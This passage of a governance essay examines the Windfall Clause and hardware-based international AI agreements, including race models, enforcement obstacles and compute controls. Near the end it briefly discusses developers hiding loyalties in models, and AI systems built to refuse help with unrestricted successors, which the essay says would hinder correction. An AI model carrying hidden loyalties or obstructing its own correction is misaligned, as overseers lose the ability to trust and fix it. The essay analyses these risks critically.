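The pledge costs little to make. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm has a 1% chance of such profits and would then owe the same amount every year, and they estimate the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. Their stated assumptions seem to imply closer to $1 billion, but a large technology company could afford either. However, firms sign the pledge because they are unlikely to owe anything, and it becomes extremely expensive if they do earn those profits, which is the one case where the pledge matters.

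In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether firms would want to join such a clause. In their model, firms race to develop transformative AI and can go faster by neglecting safety, which raises the risk of a disaster that ruins them all. To each firm, winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0.

In one of their examples, two firms each value a safe victory by the other at 0.5. The model's formulas give a 23% risk of disaster and an expected payoff of about 0.58 for each firm. If both firms pledge their entire windfall to good causes, and each values this outcome at 0.6, neither cares who wins, so neither cuts corners. The risk of disaster falls to zero, and each firm gets 0.6, slightly more than before.

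Signing the clause generally becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, for instance when more firms enter. Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to abandon the clause once they learn who is ahead. But the researchers assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal blocks it. Without that condition, investors might prefer firms that hadn't signed, an objection discussed in *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*.

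The calculation also assumes that the winner pays. Once a firm in the example has won safely, it gets 0.6 by donating the windfall and 1 by keeping it. If its rivals expect it to keep the money, they have the same reason to neglect safety as before. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, but their model doesn't include an enforcer. Their finding that the pledge is credible therefore applies during the race but not when payment is due.

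### Collecting from a firm that rich

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised this problem in a 2020 critique posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. He argues that a firm with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion in a single year on lawyers to escape the clause, while the people drafting it today might have $10 million. He knows of no court case in which one side outspent the other by close to a million to one.

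The firm would have more to spend on lawyers than the claimants, but Leike overstates the gap. If world output were $268 trillion, a firm earning $11 trillion would owe about $1.7 trillion on the proposed scale, so it would gain nothing by spending more than that on fighting the claim. Beyond some point, extra lawyers also add very little to an argument. And the claimants may not be poor. Leike himself mentions that when American states sued the tobacco companies, incentive fees took the states' legal costs above $8 billion. A claim worth hundreds of billions should attract good lawyers who will work for a share of it.

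Contract law may be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than legal fees. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, describes a firm that is close to a windfall and sells its technology to a buyer who never signed the clause. A judge would have to value profits that nobody has earned yet, and might dismiss them as speculative. If the beneficiaries had given the firm nothing in return for its pledge, the judge couldn't order the firm to keep it either. Breaking the contract might then cost the firm less than honouring it.

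The analysis suggests having a panel of experts, chosen in advance, estimate the loss. It also suggests pledging a unique class of shares, because English courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over unique shares than to make it keep a promise to pay money. If the firm issues the shares at the start, their holder doesn't have to win a lawsuit after a windfall to own part of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, already holds its stake.

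Collecting payments under the windfall clause depends on a government stronger than the firm. Such a government could also tax the windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. But the clause doesn't have to wait for legislation, and it could send money to people in other countries. If the firm had decisive AI capability, a court judgment or a tax bill would do little to constrain it. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause probably can't solve the problem of a firm that intentionally flouts it.

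### Keeping the enforcers strong

The designs so far try to restrain a promisor after it has pulled ahead. States could also try to prevent the gap from opening. Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to do this:

- States could limit the computation that goes into each model, or the total capacity of each country's data centres. A country with better algorithms could still pull ahead within these limits.
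- The leader could share its best models. Each model would run on other states' chips, which would keep it encrypted. The recipients could use it privately but not copy or alter it, and the leader couldn't take it back.
- Each group of states could have the power to disable much of the others' AI compute. The aim is to give those that are behind some leverage to demand a slower pace or a share of the technology, without their often having to use it.
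- All the most advanced development could take place in one international project.

Rival blocs could also divide control of the hardware. In one version, every chip has two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs disagree, so neither bloc has to trust the other's work.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask whether two powers would stick to such an agreement. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, if keeping the present balance is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. Let r be the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win. Neither side gains by cheating if

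W(1 − r)p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and r = 10%, the agreement holds as long as p is below about 74%, which seems achievable if each side can detect cheating quickly. But if winning is worth three times as much as the present balance (W = 3), p has to be below 37%, so even an equal chance of winning would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. A government might well value winning that highly if it believed the winner would gain decisive AI capability.

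Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten others' sovereignty, because it would let them keep their lead. States that are falling behind would do better to insist on equality early, while they still have the military and economic strength to bargain for it.

These proposals are about states, but courts and regulators could use the same way of sharing models. A developer could be required to install each new model on chips owned by an attorney general, who could use it to search millions of company messages for signs of a broken promise. To keep up with the company, the office would need a lot of computing power as well as the model. If the company could run 100,000 copies and the office only 100, the company would still get far more work done.

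The office would also be using the company's own AI to investigate it. Forethought warns that developers could hide loyalties in their models, so the office would be safer using models from several competing developers and comparing their findings. Even then, AI would mainly help the office detect a breach and argue the case, and the office would still need someone who could make the company obey.

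### Proliferation, extortion and lock-in

Sharing powerful AI with more enforcers lets more people misuse it. Encrypted chips would stop a recipient from removing a model's safeguards, but not from using its permitted abilities for harmful ends. A regulator with AI good enough to investigate a leading developer could also use it to investigate journalists or political opponents. The risk seems easier to accept for a few courts with narrow powers than for dozens of governments.

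A country that puts its chips under foreign control, or lets a machine disable its military, gives up some sovereignty. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today, and they aren't sure it should. The risk of a preventive war would have to look much greater before it agreed, and by then there might be too little time to build such a system.

Whoever can disable a promisor's chips can also demand something for leaving them on. If three blocs must all approve the renewal of every chip's licence, any one of them can demand concessions by threatening to refuse, but if two approvals are enough, two blocs can act together against the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest making it easier to extend existing rules than to adopt new ones, so that a bloc can block a change by refusing to sign without shutting down the chips.

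Patell and Guest worry that rivals will demand more commitments from a country once it can make them. In Schelling's account, bargainers gain by binding themselves, but a country that can bind itself may be pressured into promises it shouldn't make. Patell and Guest recommend concentrating on mechanisms that work for reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, but are of little use for others.

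Finally, the rules may be bad, because people would be writing them for technology that nobody yet understands. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same restrictions, which would make it harder to develop unrestricted replacements. But people may need to correct a faulty system, and this design would deliberately make that harder. Someone could also use the same technique to entrench malicious principles.

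Fixed terms reduce this danger, but they reassure rivals for only about a year at a time. Aarne and Petrie also propose a baseline of computing that no later rule could take away. They compare it to a bill of rights, though they think early versions of the hardware couldn't support it.

They also see a risk in rules that chips enforce automatically. If one state secretly found a way around the rules, they would still restrict its rivals' chips, and the agreement would increase the cheating state's lead. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only verified compliance, leaving each state free to respond as soon as it caught another cheating.
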